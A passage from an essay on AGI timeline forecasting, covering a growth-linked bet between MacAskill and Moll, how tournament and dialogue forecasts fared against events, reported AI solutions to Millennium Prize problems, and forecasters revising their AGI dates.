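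MacAskill and Moll's bet comes closer to solving the problem. It settles as soon as official figures show the growth, when the money should still be useful. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The money isn't held in escrow, so payment depends on their reputations. The bet still wouldn't suit Yudkowsky, who expected ordinary growth until AI killed everyone and so wouldn't expect to collect.

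### Differences that evidence has already settled

The two sides haven't always agreed about the near term. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected faster progress on benchmarks than superforecasters did. Kokotajlo thought the tournament's forecasts of spending on computing power were so unreasonable that he substituted his own. In 2023, Erdil forecast much slower growth in AI revenue than actually occurred.

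The tournament's four early AI results provided perhaps one or two bits of evidence for the experts, and progress in the two or three years after the 2023 dialogue provided about one bit for Kokotajlo over Erdil. If these were independent evidence for the same short-timeline view, a reader who initially gave that view a 25% probability would now give it between 57% and 73%. They aren't fully independent, since improvements in language models contributed to both, so the right figure is lower, though still well above 25%.

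Some surprises favoured neither side's forecasts of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, and neither group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had thought it likely that AI would solve even one by 2030.

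Other evidence has gone against early dates. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola (2024) expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he added that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too optimistic, and that the progress he did predict had affected research and the economy less than he expected. He moved his median to the end of 2029.

These revisions help explain why near-term forecasts look so similar now. Forecasters who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on benchmarks have had good reason to revise their dates, as Barnett did, or to find a different reason for expecting it late. Those who still expect it late mostly think the hard part comes after the benchmarks, so they forecast much the same benchmark scores as everyone else. Anyone who looks only at the people who still disagree in 2026 will therefore underestimate how much forecasters could have learned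 from the previous five years.
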